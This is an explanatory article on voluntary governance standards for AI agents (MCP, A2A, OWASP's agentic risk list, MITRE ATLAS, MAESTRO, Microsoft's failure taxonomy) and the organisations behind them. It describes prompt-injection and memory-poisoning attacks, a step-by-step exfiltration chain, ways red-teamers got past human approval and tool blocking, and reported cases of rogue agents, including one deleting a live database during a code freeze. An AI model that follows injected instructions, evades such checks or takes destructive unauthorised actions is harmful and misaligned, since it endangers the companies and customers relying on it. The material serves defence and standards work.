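# Voluntary standards for governing AI agents in companies

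## What the standards are and who writes them

Voluntary standards for AI agents are published documents that set out how a company should connect, restrict, identify or audit the agents it uses. No law requires companies to follow them. An AI agent here means a system that is built on a generative model and uses tools to act towards a goal with limited human direction. By early 2026 companies were using agents for real work. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) mentions agents that book flights, execute trades and write code. Since late 2025, security associations, software vendors and industry foundations have rapidly written rules for agents, alongside official bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

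### What an agent does that a chatbot or a script does not

A chatbot returns text, and a person has to carry out whatever it recommends. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Rafael Granados describes the user as the model's hands. The user opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email, while the model works from incomplete information.

Jiménez Santamaría (2026), in *What Agentic AI Asks of Open Source Strategy*, divides an AI agent into two parts, the model and the harness. The model reads a request and produces text, which may include a request to use a tool. The harness, which is all the code around the model, picks up that request, runs the tool, feeds the result back to the model and keeps the loop going. Nobody can fully predict what the model will produce, but the harness is ordinary software that a company can build fixed rules into.

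A script also acts without supervision, but a programmer chose its steps in advance and a security team can read them. An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just read. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that can post to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Posting a meeting summary is harmless, but once the agent has read a confidential document, it can leak the contents using the same permission. Conventional access control would allow both posts because it checks only whether the credential may reach the service.

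### Kinds of document

People use the word "standard" for several kinds of document. A specification is precise enough that two teams could build compatible software from it. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format for connecting agents to tools. A framework states what an organisation should consider or do but leaves the method open. The best-known American example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A profile adapts a framework to one technology, as NIST's Generative AI Profile does for generative AI.

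A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its products perform. ISO/IEC 42001, published by the two main international standards organisations, is a management-system standard for AI. A company that follows it can ask an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. None of these documents is binding by itself, although a customer can require one in a contract. Laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, are binding. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

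### Connecting agents and limiting them

The most widely used specifications for agents deal with communication. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server offers capabilities such as querying a database, and a client in the harness can use any such server through the same protocol. A company can therefore write one connection to its database instead of one for each agent product.

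Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents with each other. An agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its capabilities and how to contact it. A second agent reads the card, agrees with the first on how to exchange material, and delegates a task. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as vertical, connecting agents to tools, and A2A as horizontal, connecting agents to other agents. Before A2A, developers had to write custom code for each new pairing of agents built on different frameworks.

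Neither protocol determines whether a particular action is wise. MCP includes rules on authorization, but an agent authorized to use the mail server can still send the wrong file to the wrong person. A second group of standards addresses this problem by limiting what agents may do. Two specifications from 2026, the Agent Control Standard and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (both abbreviated ACS), define points at which software can check a proposed action and stop it.

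Michael Bargury, who co-created the Agent Control Standard, said in its announcement that the industry "has standardized how agents communicate, but not the control layer." Bargury is also chief technology officer of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, so his claim needs support from other sources, and two provide some. *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (Boysel, 2026) sorted 116 open-source agent projects into five groups, of which operations and safety was the smallest. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) reviewed fifteen research papers and nine official documents, and concluded that the official frameworks define duties but don't specify where a running system would block a forbidden action. Koch and Wellbrock are independent researchers, and their paper doesn't offer a control product.

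### Growth since late 2025

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. The new foundation began with three donated projects: MCP from Anthropic; goose, an agent harness from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). MCP was the most important for companies, with more than 10,000 published servers a year after its release. A day later, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), part of a long-established software security community, published its list of the ten main risks of agent applications.

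Membership of the new foundation grew quickly, from 146 organisations in February (Salivio, 2026, *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*) to 190 on 18 May (Linux Foundation, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*) and 305 on 22 October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Banks and universities joined along with the software companies. JPMorgan Chase and American Express joined in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), the University of Washington and Pennsylvania State University in May, and Royal Bank of Canada in October.

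Zenity's staff launched the Agent Control Standard, a specification for limiting agents, on 27 May 2026, and Microsoft (2026) announced its own on 2 June. Some consolidation followed when A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August and the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* that the foundation hosted ten projects by late October. The four newest came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba, and cover model interfaces, reusable instructions for agents, and the closed test environments where developers train and run agents.

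| Document | Issuer | Date | Type | Licence | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Anthropic; Agentic AI Foundation since December 2025 | November 2024; new version July 2026 | Specification | Apache 2.0 | Anyone may propose; core maintainers vote; lead maintainers can veto |
| Agent2Agent | A2A Protocol community; Agentic AI Foundation since August 2026 | Version 1.0, March 2026 | Specification | Apache 2.0 | The project's community, under the foundation |
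| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project | December 2025 | Risk taxonomy | Open licence | Project leads, with contributors and a review board |
| Agent Control Standard | Group coordinated from Zenity; OWASP since September 2026 | May 2026 | Specification | MIT | Open to participants; two Zenity employees coordinated it at launch |
| Agent Control Specification | Microsoft | June 2026 | Specification | MIT | Microsoft's team; outsiders may submit proposals and code |

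The Apache and MIT licences let anyone use, copy and alter the material free of charge, including for commercial purposes. They don't give anyone a say over the official version. The last column is more useful for seeing who has that say.

### Who writes the text and who pays

Judging by the authors' employers, the standards seem to come from something like an industry association with open membership. Issuers tend to describe the standards as community work, which may suggest a grassroots movement instead.

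More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the OWASP list, and the review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Keren Katz, who co-led the list, worked at Tenable, and Steve Wilson, co-chair of the project's board, worked at Exabeam. Both companies sell security software. John Sotiropoulos, another co-lead, also represented OWASP in NIST's AI safety consortium and wrote an implementation guide for a British government code, according to a biography in Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*. When documents from different bodies share an author, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

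The project's sponsors also have products to sell. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) welcomed eight new sponsors in March, among them the agent security companies NeuralTrust and Straiker. It also noted that larger security firms had bought five former sponsors, including Lakera (bought by Check Point) and Pangea (bought by CrowdStrike), and took this as a sign of its influence on the market. Zenity is one company that has benefited from the project. In *The OWASP GenAI Security Project presents the Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, it offers customers a guide to reducing the listed risks with its platform. When Zenity raised $125 million, its investor Intel Capital cited the company's OWASP contributions as one of its strengths (*Zenity Raises $125 Million*, 2026).

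Security vendors have a reason to favour risks for which a customer can buy a remedy. This does not make the list wrong. Vendors see attacks that other people do not, and they are often the only ones with staff to spare for the work.

MCP has formal rules against company control. Since July 2025, anyone has been able to propose a change, as Model Context Protocol (2025) set out. Seats in the project's governance belong to individuals, not their employers, to "prevent capture by any single organization," according to a copy of the rules from Model Context Protocol. Although Anthropic has given the protocol away, both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for the company. They can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers, and only they can propose amendments to the governance rules. These amendments need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers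 and from a Linux Foundation entity, which is a real check on the lead maintainers' power. The core group also includes people from rival companies, such as Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, whose appointment Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April, and Nick Cooper of OpenAI.

Counting contributions gives a more favourable picture. Boysel found the smallest set of organisations that together account for at least half of a project's contributions, then divided their combined share by the number of organisations. If one company supplies 60% of the work, the score is 0.6. If it takes three companies to reach 51%, the score is 0.17, and the project is less exposed to any one of them. MCP, AGENTS.md and goose all did well on this measure. The popular agent framework LangChain did badly, and OpenAI's Agents SDK depended on one organisation and had incomplete governance documents. However,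 Boysel wrote for the Agentic AI Foundation, which was grading its own projects, and the report recommends that others consider moving to a neutral home such as the foundation. The measure also doesn't show who makes decisions, so a project could score well with code from dozens of companies even if two people hold the veto.

Membership fees buy a different kind of influence. The Agentic AI Foundation charges $350,000 for Platinum membership, on top of Linux Foundation membership. This includes a guaranteed seat on the governing board and direct input on strategy and on which projects to accept. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight available Platinum places at the start. Gold members pay $200,000 and may nominate candidates for a shared, elected seat. According to the foundation's successive announcements, about 50 organisations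 had joined at that level by October. At list prices, Gold members therefore pay about $10 million in total, compared with $2.8 million from Platinum members, but have less influence.

Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free as non-voting Associates. Twelve Associates joined in May, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) lists another 21, and 18 joined in October. That makes 51, or about one member in six. They include NIST and Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation.

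The fees drew criticism at once. On a mailing list of the web standards body W3C, Melvin Carvalho wrote that the foundation looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees of W3C itself and the Eclipse Foundation, and argued that fees like these mostly pay administrators' salaries. This is a fair answer to whether the fees are unusual, but it does not address the board seats. The Agentic AI Foundation is open about wanting members to steer, and wrote of organisations with a view on where agents should go, "we want them holding the pen". However, board membership does not carry a vote on the text of MCP, which the maintainers still control.

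### Why companies give standards away

Companies spend money writing specifications that competitors can use for free. Economists usually explain this by network effects, meaning that a format becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. A company can then profit from the format's spread by selling something the format makes more useful. Anthropic sells access to models, which are worth more when they can reach thousands of tools. According to its product chief, Mike Krieger, MCP began as an internal fix for a problem the company's own teams had. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have all since adopted Anthropic's design, so its competitors share the benefit.

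OpenAI's donation of Open Responses in October 2026 is a clearer case. Open Responses is a common template for the interfaces through which software calls a model, and OpenAI based it on its own interface. Deutscher points out that customers can now switch more easily between OpenAI and other providers. OpenAI gives up some of its hold on existing customers, but it benefits because competitors who adopt the template have to adapt to it, while developers who already know OpenAI's interface have nothing new to learn. Jiménez Santamaría of the Linux Foundation tells companies that early participation in emerging standards "creates strategic influence".

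Buyers' demands also play a part. A company that builds its operations on a supplier's private format risks the supplier later raising the price or closing the format. A promise not to do so is more credible when the supplier has handed the project to someone else under a licence that permits copying. Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services made roughly this argument when the foundation launched, saying that a vendor-neutral home lets developers invest in MCP with confidence. Microsoft cites a different demand for its control specification, saying customers told it that they were already patching together their own checks and that every team had built some version of the same thing.

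Other members' reasons for joining fit their products fairly closely. GoDaddy, which registers domain names, says it joined to help tie agents to verifiable identities through the open standards that websites already use. TRON, a blockchain company, wants agents to be able to exchange value on blockchains.

Another possible motive is to influence what the law will require in practice. The Agent Control Standard announcement cites the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, and argues that all such texts agree on what is needed but none specifies how to do it. If regulators and auditors accepted one company's design as the normal way to meet a vague duty, its competitors would have to follow it, and officials would have less reason to write their own specifications. There is less evidence for this motive than for the others. The announcement treats regulation as a source of demand, which doesn't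 show an attempt to change the rules.

Standards written out of self-interest can still benefit the public. Everyone gains from a shared list of attacks or a common tool format, but no single company has much reason to pay for one. Membership fees are a workable way to share the expense. A small firm can read the OWASP guides and build on MCP for free, on the same terms as Microsoft. Common formats also make it easier to leave a supplier. The case for public benefit is weaker on representation. Customers whose data an agent handles and employees who work beside it have no vote in the foundation. Consumer Reports, which might speak for some of them, has no vote either.

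Open licences allow anyone dissatisfied with the MCP specification to copy it and develop it differently. But the network effects that made MCP worth giving away also make it hard to leave, because the developers of a rival version would have to persuade the operators of more than 10,000 servers to support it.

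## Lists of agent risks and how far they agree

Before a company can decide what to stop an agent from doing, it needs to know what can go wrong. It can use a risk taxonomy, an ordered list that names the ways a system can cause or suffer harm. Vendors compare their products with these lists, and other standards use their terms. The best-known list for agents comes from OWASP. The main alternatives come from the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), MITRE (a nonprofit that does research for the US government), Microsoft and NIST.

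The five bodies largely agree on which attacks matter and often use similar names for them. They agree less on what causes the attacks, how serious each one is and what to do about it, and least on failures that happen without an attacker.

### How people make a list of risks

OWASP relied mainly on consulting experts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) reports thousands of comments and reviews by security agencies, regulators, vendors and researchers. Consultation is quick and draws on unpublished experience, but experts tend to favour including risks they have met in their own work. A limit of ten entries also forces the organisers to merge some risks and drop others.

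Other authors start from incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue with 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list. MITRE (2026) studied attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in January 2026, to find the steps attackers rely on. This method keeps a list tied to real events, but companies have little reason to report a failure that no outsider has noticed. An agent that makes slightly bad purchases for a year may never appear in a catalogue. The method also misses risks that have not yet caused an incident.

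A team can do threat modelling without any incidents to study, by drawing a diagram of the system and asking how each part could fail or come under attack. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* explains that the company used a variant from engineering, called failure mode and effects analysis, for the first version of its taxonomy. The team listed the ways current and future agent systems could fail and worked out the consequences.

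Threat modelling produces plausible threats faster than anyone can check them. For *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) described agent systems in 86 chapters, then prompted a generative model for threats to each component and got about 1,700 candidates. One threat they kept involves approval requests that are granted automatically if nobody answers within two hours. An attacker could submit one on a Friday, and it would take effect before anyone looked at it on Monday. This could well happen, but the method doesn't estimate how often it does.

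Red-teaming, in which testers attack a working system, gives better evidence that an attack is possible. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on twelve months of such tests, which "confirmed some predictions, falsified others" and revealed failures the team had not expected. But because red-teamers act as attackers, they are less likely to find accidents or problems that take months to develop. Their results also depend on which systems they could access.

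### OWASP's ten entries

OWASP numbers the entries in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, which wrote the list. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real case for six of the entries. The examples below for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09 are invented.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's content changes the agent's objective or plan | EchoLeak: hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data |
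| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in an unsafe way | Amazon Q: an attacker planted instructions to delete files and cloud resources in Amazon's coding assistant |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Credentials let the agent act far beyond its job | An invoice agent uses the finance director's login and can approve its own payments |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads a tool or other component that an attacker has poisoned | GitHub MCP: text in a public project led an agent to expose private code |
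| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes and runs a command that gives an attacker control | AutoGPT: a web page led the agent to run an attacker's code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later decisions | Gemini: a researcher used a document to plant false memories in Google's assistant |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other | A forged message from the "stock agent" makes the purchasing agent order 10,000 parts |
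| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent and grows | A pricing agent confuses two currencies, and the sales and accounting agents act on the wrong price |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts a convincing but wrong output and takes the harmful step | A manager approves a change of bank details because the agent explains it well |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role | Replit: a coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes |

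Many incidents fit more than one entry. In the Amazon Q case, the attacker altered the product before customers received it, so the case is also a supply chain failure. *The Agent Incident Registry* therefore allows several codes per record and gives a rule for each code. Under its rules, ASI02 applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely but stays within its privileges. ASI09 applies when a person takes the decisive action after relying too much on the agent. If a company counts its incidents by OWASP entry, the counts will probably add up to more than the number of incidents.

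The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes OWASP's lists as accessible and testable, but also as deliberately narrow, short on detail about how attacks happen, and hard to turn into controls. Cisco was presenting a broader framework of its own, so it had a reason to look for gaps. The criticism about detail is still sound, because MITRE uses several separate entries for attacks that OWASP groups under ASI01.

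### The main rivals

**MAESTRO** (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), the Cloud Security Alliance's framework, is more a method for finding threats than a list of them. Huang (2025) introduced it in February 2025 in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. A team divides its system into layers, then looks for threats within each layer, and then for threats that pass from one layer to another. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, describes the seven original layers as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem.

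The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* for open peer review on 22 June 2026. The framework has ten layers in three domains, with governance, safety, monitoring and identity management running across the others. The alliance compares a compromised agent to an insider threat with legitimate credentials that works at machine speed. A layered method can reveal risks specific to one company's system, but two teams may produce different lists. The method also takes work that many companies have not done. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call the framework a "conceptual map" and observe that developers are putting agents into production without threat models.

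**MITRE ATLAS** is a public database of attacks on AI systems. Its two main levels are tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as stealing data, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. The July version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the database monthly and that a project with 16 companies helped to add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

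An attack on a company might combine several of these entries. An attacker first asks a customer service agent what tools it has, which is "Discover AI Agent Configuration". The attacker then sends the company an email containing hidden instructions ("Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application"). When the agent opens the email, the instructions take effect as an indirect prompt injection. The agent then uses its mail tool to send customer records to the attacker, which is "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation". A security team can look for a way to stop the attack at each step, which is harder with a single entry called Agent Goal Hijack.

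MITRE also labels each technique by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means researchers have shown it can work, "Demonstrated" means testers have used it against a realistic system, and "Realized" means real attackers have used it. Exfiltration through an agent's tools is labeled Realized, while poisoning the data that a tool retrieves is labeled only Feasible.

**Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes.** Microsoft's AI red team published its first version in April 2025. It separated failures that are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from older problems that agents make worse, such as prompt injection. The second version, from June 2026, added seven categories:

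- Agentic supply chain compromise, in which a plugin or tool contains hostile instructions in ordinary language.
- Goal hijacking, in which instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent towards another goal.
- Inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have and a coordinating agent believes it.
- Visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen, for example through text too small for a person to read.
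- Session context contamination, in which material from early in a long session biases later steps.
- Abuse of MCP and plugins, including a hostile server that overrides a trusted one.
- Capability disclosure, in which an agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules.

Microsoft's testers got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. They tired people out with requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In many of the most damaging attacks, they first got the agent to reveal how it worked, often simply by asking.

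NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) is the oldest official text in this group, and its current edition dates from March 2025. It sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private information or misusing the system. It has only a short section on agents, which explains that they are open to the same prompt injections as other systems built on language models, but that an injection can do more damage when the system can run code or send data. The document is a good source of definitions for attacks but has little on how agents affect each other.

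### Five risks compared

The table matches five risks across the lists, and "nearest" marks a partial match. MAESTRO has few ready-made entries, so its column gives suggested starting points for an analyst, using the layer names from the first version.

| Risk | OWASP | Microsoft | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Cross-domain prompt injection; goal hijacking | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Indirect prompt injection | Data operations |
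| Excess privilege | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Incorrect permissions; excessive agency | Nearest: AI Agent Tool Invocation; Privilege Escalation | No attack class; separate permissions are a remedy | Security and compliance |
| Poisoned memory | ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Memory poisoning; session context contamination | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Nearest: knowledge base poisoning | Data operations |
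| Cascading errors between agents | ASI08 Cascading Failures | Nearest: inter-agent trust escalation | No tactic for accidental faults | Nearest: self-propagating injection | Agent ecosystem, then across layers |
| A goal nobody gave the agent | ASI10 Rogue Agents, in part | Nearest: prioritisation leading to user safety issues | No tactic without an adversary | Outside its scope | Agent ecosystem, then across layers |

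Hidden instructions are the clearest example of one risk with several names. Microsoft's "cross-domain prompt injection" is what MITRE and NIST call indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads an attacker's text in an email or web page and treats it as an instruction. OWASP lists this under Agent Goal Hijack, a name that describes the result. Microsoft now also has a goal hijacking category, but it is narrower than OWASP's. It covers instructions that seem to serve the user's task but change the agent's final goal without taking over the whole agent.

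The lists also categorize memory poisoning differently. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* has one sub-technique for an agent's lasting memory and another for a single conversation thread. Microsoft lists memory poisoning and session contamination as separate failures, while OWASP covers both in one entry. These differences are minor, and a company can translate between the lists without much trouble.

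The lists differ in substance on supply chains. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the GitHub MCP case as an example of poisoned components. MITRE reserves "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" for tools that are themselves malicious or compromised, and has a separate entry for harmful data that a legitimate tool fetches. In the GitHub case, the tool correctly retrieved text that an attacker had posted, so by MITRE's definitions the tool was not poisoned. The distinction affects what a company should do, because checking a tool's origin before installing it helps against a malicious tool but would not have stopped this attack.

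"Rogue agent" is the most confusing term because it has at least three meanings. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduce ASI10 with agents that show "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Auth0, which sells login software, summarises the same entry as compromised agents that leave their intended scope. The rules of *The Agent Incident Registry* also include agents that an adversary operates. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a news report on Microsoft's first taxonomy, uses the term for agents that somebody has injected into a system. A company might need better alignment testing for an agent that develops a harmful aim by itself, but stopping a criminal from planting an agent is a matter of access control. A vendor that truthfully claims to address "rogue agents" could therefore help with only one of these problems.

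The lists mainly leave out risks that involve no attacker. All 16 of MITRE's tactics describe something an adversary does, and NIST's document deals with adversarial attacks by definition. Neither has a category that clearly fits an accidental error by a pricing agent that other agents then repeat. NIST's nearest entry, self-propagating injection, covers hostile instructions that spread from system to system like a computer worm, and a check for hostile text would miss the pricing error.

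Among the lists, only OWASP's has a main entry for an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it, and that entry also covers compromised agents. Microsoft's nearest category is for an agent that puts its assigned goal ahead of users' safety. MITRE comes close in an entry about attackers who launch their own agents, where it notes that an autonomous agent "also represents a loss of control for the adversary". A risk profile from the University of California, Berkeley, gives more space to loss of control.

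### What studies have measured

Nguyen and colleagues made the most ambitious numerical comparison. They reduced their 1,700 AI-generated candidates to 193 main threats in nine categories, and an expert in agent systems reviewed the material for accuracy. They scored 16 security frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic work scored highest overall, at 65.3%. Average scores were lowest for unpredictable behaviour (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). Five threats were not covered by any framework.

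OWASP's leading score of 65.3% may be its average score divided by the maximum of three, rather than the share of risks it covers. That would be consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just under 2, the minimum the researchers expected. If a score of 1 means no coverage, a framework with nothing relevant in it would still get 33%, and OWASP would be slightly less than halfway from no coverage to full coverage.

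The choice of threats also affects the ranking. The researchers told the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models, partly to avoid repeating NIST's publications, so documents about single models were likely to score badly. The model was presumably also trained on published security writing, so some of its threats may repeat ideas from the frameworks under test. The study measures how much of a separate list each framework covers, not how far the frameworks overlap, so two frameworks could each score 50% by covering opposite halves of the list.

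*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) includes a crosswalk, a table that matches eight categories of AI risk to the items in other frameworks, including NIST's, the OECD's and OWASP's. Bias, privacy and security have the broadest coverage. Only frameworks written for agents closely match the category for agent risks. Each cell records the best match for any subcategory, so one close match can make a whole category look well covered. The lack of close matches in the general frameworks is therefore more informative than the close matches in the agent-specific ones. A company that follows a general AI framework probably still needs a separate list of agent risks.

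### What the lists agree on

According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), the security literature "has converged on a small set of authoritative threat catalogs". People do cite the same few lists, and the lists increasingly use the same names for the main attacks. A security engineer can recognise prompt injection in the OWASP, MITRE, Microsoft and NIST lists, for example. But MITRE has renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" (*Updates*, 2025), so a table matching terms across the lists can go out of date within a year.

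There is less agreement on causes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* also describes a causal account by the software developer Simon Willison, called the lethal trifecta. An agent is exposed to data theft when it can see private data, reads content from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. If a company removes any one of the three, an injected instruction can no longer make the agent send the data out. OWASP's entries don't follow a single causal scheme. Goal hijacking is a result, the supply chain is a route into the system, and insecure communication is a weakness, so one incident can fit three entries. Microsoft noticed a similar problem in the first version of its own list and added goal hijacking to separate how an attacker gets in from what the attacker wants to achieve.

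The lists don't rate severity on a common scale. OWASP links its list to a separate project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring Standard. MITRE's labels show whether anyone has used a technique, not how much harm it does. Microsoft reports which failures its testers exploited most often, which depends partly on what they tried. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns against reading its counts as estimates of prevalence or risk. A company therefore has to judge from its own systems, rather than from these lists, whether poisoned memory deserves more money than excess privilege.

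The recommended remedies are broadly similar but differ in their details. OWASP promotes "least agency", which Aikido, a security vendor, explains as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. Microsoft recommends cryptographic proof of identity for agents in high-risk settings, and the Cloud Security Alliance includes identity management in its framework. NIST suggests giving different permissions to the models that handle untrusted content. All of these measures limit what an agent can do after something goes wrong.

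Human approval, which is meant to stop an agent from taking harmful actions, is more contentious. Microsoft's testers bypassed it more consistently than anything else. Microsoft still recommends it, but says the software should break a compound action into its parts and describe it to the approver from the underlying tool calls, because the agent's own description may be misleading. Automatic defences have limits too. Some agents block certain tools during any turn in which they have read untrusted text, but MITRE lists an attack that gets around this by telling the agent to wait for the user's next message before acting.

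### Whether the agreement is independent

The groups behind the five lists are closely connected, so the agreement between the lists is weaker evidence. OWASP's review board included Apostol Vassilev of NIST and Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who both helped write NIST AI 100-2. It also included Peter Bryan and Dan Jones, leaders of the Microsoft red team that publishes the failure-mode taxonomy.

Other links involve MITRE. ATLAS grew out of a project that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations began in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), and Microsoft still contributes to it. Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 agent techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS, and Zenity's Michael Bargury was another of OWASP's reviewers. MAESTRO is also linked to OWASP. The reference guide *MAESTRO* credits the method to both the Cloud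 Security Alliance and OWASP's agentic initiative, and presents it as a complement to OWASP's earlier list of threats.

Some lists also agree because one copied from another, which is normal and often useful. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note with satisfaction that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's earlier work. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, repeats OWASP's entries for banks in its reference page *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, so a bank that finds the same ten risks in both places has not found independent support for them.

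Microsoft's second version seems to combine copying with independent evidence. Two of its seven new categories, goal hijacking and agentic supply chain compromise, closely resemble the names of OWASP entries that Microsoft staff had reviewed six months earlier, so the vocabulary was probably shared. But Microsoft's team also had its own evidence from a year of attacking deployed agents, which showed that prompt injection through outside content was still the most reliable way in. The testers often combined prompt injection with memory poisoning, so that a single successful injection affected later sessions.

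Tests against working systems support the lists' agreement on hidden instructions and poisoned memory. The lists agree less on cascading errors and agents with goals of their own, and red-teaming is poorly suited to supplying evidence about these risks. The lists alone don't show whether these risks are rare or are left out because most of the people who write the lists work in security and are used to looking for an attacker.

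### What "covers all ten OWASP risks" means

Vendors often advertise that a product covers all ten OWASP risks, and Microsoft makes a similar claim for its Agent Governance Toolkit. Such a claim normally means that someone has matched each risk on the list to at least one product feature. It does not show how many attacks the product would stop.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs and outputs for signs of danger, and compares its risk taxonomy with three OWASP lists. The taxonomy covers 8 of the 10 risks for language model applications (80%), 8 of the 17 in OWASP's earlier list of agent threats (47%), and 6 of the 10 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (60%). Coverage therefore depends on the list used, and none of these percentages is a detection rate. The developers acknowledge that the guardrail examines one turn at a time, so it doesn't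 address cascading failures between agents or problems such as weak sandboxing and missing audit logs.

A product that covers more of the entries can stop fewer attacks. Suppose a company faces equal numbers of attacks under each of the ten entries. Product A has a feature for every entry, which gives it 100% coverage, but each feature stops only one attack in five, so it stops 20% of all attacks. Product B covers only six entries, or 60%, but stops nine attacks in ten under those six, so it stops 54% of all attacks.

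Broad entries make it easy for a vendor to claim complete coverage. It can claim to cover ASI09 with a product that asks a person to confirm each payment, even if that person is so tired of requests that they approve everything. It can claim to cover ASI10 with a product that blocks unknown agents, even if the product does nothing to stop a company's own agent from deleting a database. Microsoft describes its taxonomy as "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and tells developers to ask whether each failure can occur in their system and which control would detect or prevent it. A buyer can similarly ask a vendor which attacks it ran, how often they succeeded with and without the product, and whether the testers knew how the product worked when they attacked it.

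## Specifications that check an agent's actions as it works

The easiest way to prevent unwanted actions while an agent is working is to put a rule in its instructions, such as "never refund more than $200". Microsoft describes such instructions as useful but unenforceable, because the model receives them in the same stream of text as customers' messages, some of which an attacker may have written. A runtime policy check uses ordinary software outside the model to examine each action the agent proposes. The software can block an action even when an attacker has manipulated the model.

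Five designs for controlling agents in this way appeared between October 2025 and June 2026. Most follow a similar procedure, but a policy written for one doesn't run in another without changes. In all five, the software can enforce only the rules that somebody thought to write, using information that somebody arranged to collect.

### One refund, step by step

Take an invented example, an agent that reads a shop's customer email and can pay refunds of up to $200 without asking anyone. The shop might write this policy for its refund tool, with the first rule that fits deciding the case:

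| Rule | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shop has no matching order, or the refund is larger than the price paid | Deny |
| 2 | The money would go anywhere except the card that paid for the order | Deny |
| 3 | The amount is over $200 | Ask a person |
| 4 | Anything else | Allow |

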